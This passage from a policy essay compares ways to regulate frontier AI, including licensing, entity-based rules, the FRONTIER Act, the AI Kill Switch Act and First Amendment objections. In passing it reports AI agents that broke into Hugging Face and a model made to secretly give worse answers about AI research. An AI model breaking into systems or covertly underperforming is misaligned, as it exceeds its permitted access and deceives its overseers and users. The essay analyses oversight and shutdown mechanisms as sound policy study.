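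Smith, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, wanted licenses to cover all three stages because some harm can happen before release. For instance, a rival country could steal a model from an insecure data center during training, and a license required only for release would come too late to prevent that. The licenses would require security measures, regular tests and monitoring after release. Supporters of licensing also argued that the possible harms were too severe to leave to lawsuits.

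Smith acknowledged a weakness in the proposal. It would require developers to demonstrate that their models behaved safely, but the science of testing models was at an early stage, and most of the experts worked in industry and universities rather than government. Smith also warned that excessive requirements could entrench a few powerful companies.

In 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy. Developers above a threshold of computing power would have to submit their models for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

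Checking each model before release is appealing because it may be the last chance to stop something irreversible. It would also be mandatory for every developer above the threshold, unlike the voluntary US review. But an agency that can delay a release while it runs tests can block it without formally refusing, as the DEA did with cannabis growers by never deciding their applications. A shortage of testers would also delay releases regardless of how dangerous the models are.

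### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose "entity-based" regulation, which is closer to a general license than to entity-specific authorization. Their rules would impose the same duties on every company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on AI research and development, and no official would approve companies by name.

The features of a model make poor thresholds for regulation. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI's o1-mini, released the same year, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below that line. Its performance came partly from the time it spent working on each question, which a measure of training does not capture. If the threshold were based on dangerous abilities instead, developers could avoid regulation by not looking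 for them.

One problem with rules based on uses is that lawmakers would have to foresee what people will do with a general-purpose system. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a Texas bill that would have required risk plans for AI systems used in decisions about jobs. The bill defined these decisions so broadly that a small business advertising a vacancy on social media might have needed a plan.

Some proponents of regulating AI developers as companies compare them to banks. A drug that has left the factory usually doesn't become more dangerous because of what its maker does later, but a failure inside a bank can quickly make a safe product risky. A developer can likewise lose control of a safe-looking model by failing to vet its staff or secure its computers. Regulating the company can cover these risks, including those from models it uses only internally.

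A spending threshold would not cover a small company that makes someone else's published model more dangerous, and it does not determine which operators should get a version with fewer safeguards. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not claim that regulating developers should replace every other kind of rule, so a government could combine their approach with separate rules for access.

### Licensing without a statute

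Dean Ball, who co-wrote that proposal before joining the White House's science office, later criticized the Trump administration's handling of Anthropic. In *Leviathan Waking*, published in Hyperdimensional four days after the first export letter, Ball argues that in practice frontier developers now need the government's explicit approval, whatever the executive order says. The officials who judged the jailbreak had little time or technical background and already disliked the company.

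Ball compares this with the Food and Drug Administration. The FDA can refuse a drug only for reasons listed in a statute, it must explain the refusal in writing, and the company can appeal within the agency and then to the courts. Ball doesn't want an FDA for AI, and instead proposes a law under which Congress decides political questions, such as how much risk of catastrophe to accept, and competing private bodies under public supervision decide technical ones. Ball takes this division from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield.

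Ball uses Anthropic to illustrate both political and technical questions. Whether the company could fairly make Fable 5 secretly give worse answers about AI research, as it briefly did, is a political question. How serious a jailbreak is would be a technical one. But the two are hard to separate, because a private body that judges a jailbreak serious enough to stop a release is also deciding how much risk the public should bear.

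The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes a similar complaint from the left. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos 5 may have been legitimate, but objects to the secrecy and to the president having sole control. It argues that under unpublished rules, the administration could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee. A president could also hold back one company's model and approve one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Both cases are hypothetical, but outsiders would struggle to detect a real one without published criteria or reasons.

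The center wants Congress to give the executive branch a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Court review under existing law might not be enough. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority for the June order plausible, though the facts were unclear. The override would also be hard to use, because under *INS v. Chadha* (1983) Congress can cancel an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. Congress could avoid this by making restrictions expire unless it extends them.

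Some critics oppose both improvised orders and formal licensing before release. Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* argues that unexplained orders will make companies hold back new models, because every model will have weaknesses that need fixing. It also suggests that Anthropic will use the episode to press for FDA-style licensing. A company's support for a rule is a reason to check whether smaller competitors could comply, though it doesn't make the rule bad.

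### The FRONTIER Act

The bill closest to Ball's approach is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. The Commerce Department would license private "independent verification organizations" to judge the largest developers' precautions, but would not license models or operators. The table shows the bill's three levels of duties, each adding to the one above it, and is based partly on Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

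| Developer | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontier** | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious safety incidents |
| **Large frontier** | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; have an outsider audit compliance every year |
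| **Very large frontier** | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Have a licensed verifier judge whether its precautions are adequate |

A developer could release a model without waiting for approval, so the system is much like a general license with registration and outside checks. But the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The term means a present or impending risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack. A suspension or restriction could apply to every user or only to particular people or uses.

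A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order was issued. It would have ten days to request a hearing, and the department would have 30 days from the request to hold the hearing and decide. The government would have to share the information it relied on and show that the evidence was adequate. A final order would need written findings and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made new findings.

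This would have given Anthropic much more than it got in June. Commerce would have had to set out its basis for the order and say what would end it. If the Amazon technique really added nothing to what weaker models could do, Commerce would also have struggled to show a catastrophic risk.

But the bill has a serious gap in court review. Courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order until a final one replaced it. The June restrictions lasted 18 days, so under the bill they could have ended before a court could hear any other challenge. The bill also makes its procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce justified its June letter by the danger of use by foreign military intelligence, so it might argue that this clause doesn't cover a similar letter.

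Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill but finds two faults in its thresholds. A research company could spend over $10 billion before earning any revenue without counting as very large. The Commerce Department could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power. Both provisions would be easy to amend.

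The bill would replace much of what the states have done. Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft had frontier rules that closely followed those of California, New York and Illinois, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. More than 200 state legislators opposed that draft because it would have overridden state laws. The new version would override fewer state laws, but would still bar states from imposing their own frontier transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers.

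OpenAI has endorsed the bill, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports. The sponsors introduced it on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of September.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Developers would also have to report incidents and keep the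 records investigators need. The bill would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year, according to a news report published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026).

Lieu and Moran point to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face and to the government's "awkward" use of export law against Anthropic. Their bill would give officials an explicit power to intervene after a release, but it would not require approval beforehand. Developers could offer a model only if they were able to withdraw it. This requirement suits hosted models well, but developers can't switch off other people's copies of published weights. Applied strictly, it could stop covered companies from publishing the weights of their strongest models.

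Congress would need to reconcile the two bills before passing both. Under the FRONTIER Act, no other law authorizes restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk unless it expressly refers to the Act's procedure. Without such a reference, Homeland Security might be unable to use its new power in the emergencies the sponsors have in mind.

### Constitutional objections

Requiring a license to publish is a prior restraint, which American courts treat with great suspicion. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel struck down export licensing of encryption source code as a prior restraint. The full court later withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

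Neither case settles whether weights are speech. Nobody reads billions of weights to exchange ideas, the way programmers read source code. A government could also argue that it is regulating what a model does, such as breaking into computers, rather than any message. That argument is stronger for a restriction on cyberattack tools than for a review of a chatbot's opinions. A content review like China's would almost certainly be unconstitutional in the United States.

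If a license restricts speech because of its content, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, requires that any delay be brief, that a court decide promptly and that the censor bear the burden of proof. The Supreme Court held in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) that permits unrelated to content don't need all these safeguards. A court would have to decide which case applies to the FRONTIER Act's provisional orders before it could say whether 45 days without ordinary court review is too long.

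A permit system is also open to challenge if it gives officials unlimited discretion. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let a mayor decide which newspapers could put vending boxes on city property, because nothing in the rule prevented the mayor from favoring friendly papers. Secret criteria for releasing AI models raise the same objection. The Center for American Progress worries that officials could privately demand changes to a model's content before release. But if a company agrees to a voluntary review, a court may find no government order to strike down.

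Due process also requires fair procedures before the government takes away a valuable right, though officials can usually act first in an emergency if a prompt hearing follows. Under *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), Congress cannot give private parties regulatory power over an industry. The FRONTIER Act's use of private verifiers probably doesn't violate this rule, because Commerce supervises them and only the Secretary can stop a model.

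### Mixed designs

A law could let any developer release a model under published conditions if it notifies the government and submits the model for testing 30 days beforehand. The release would go ahead unless officials objected in writing within those 30 days, so, as with larger house extensions in England, an agency could not block it merely by failing to answer. But testers who ran out of time would have to either allow the release or object just to gain time, and the deadline would barely constrain them if they could object without giving evidence.

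Delay also has a commercial cost. In an essay that Willison (2026) quotes, Ball argues that developers have only a few months to earn back what a model cost before competitors catch up. If a model led for four months, a 30-day wait could use up a quarter of its lead. The loss would be smaller if the wait overlapped with the developer's own testing, or if competitors had to wait too, though foreign developers might not have to.

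Another option is to reserve named approval for the riskiest access, such as a model that writes exploits without the usual safeguards, and leave ordinary use to general rules. This keeps the number of reviews manageable. It also addresses another of Ball's points, that nobody is building $100 billion data centers to serve 100 companies chosen by the government. But the line between risky and ordinary access will move whenever a public model catches up with a restricted one, as Opus 5.5 already has on one test. Once anyone can get the same abilities elsewhere, requiring approval mainly protects the companies that are already approved.

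An expiry date would force officials to justify such a restriction again. The buprenorphine waiver had no expiry date and lasted 22 years. But renewal can become automatic, as it has for most doctors registered with the DEA. The law would therefore have to require new evidence for each renewal, as the FRONTIER Act does for final orders.

Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce favoritism on any access list. Precise criteria, such as two certified testers and a year in business, are easy to check but exclude a skilled researcher who works alone. Criteria flexible enough to admit that researcher restore much of the officials' discretion. An appeal can correct some bad decisions, but it may take longer than the head start the applicant wanted. A small security firm would probably benefit more from a written reason within a few days and a quick review by someone else than from a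 court case it can't afford.

Governments could also leave much of the checking to private auditors. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that limits on development and deployment can be made verifiable and open to independent audit. King expects competition to reward auditors who are fast and competent. Competition could also reward lenient auditors, because under the FRONTIER Act each very large developer chooses its own verifier. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks selling mortgage securities paid for the ratings.

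The FRONTIER Act requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry and lets the Commerce Department revoke their licenses or order extra assessments. But it protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless someone proves willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. This protection may encourage good firms to enter a risky business, but it leaves Commerce with most of the responsibility for catching careless ones. Commerce would therefore need enough experts of its own to tell a thorough assessment from a superficial one.
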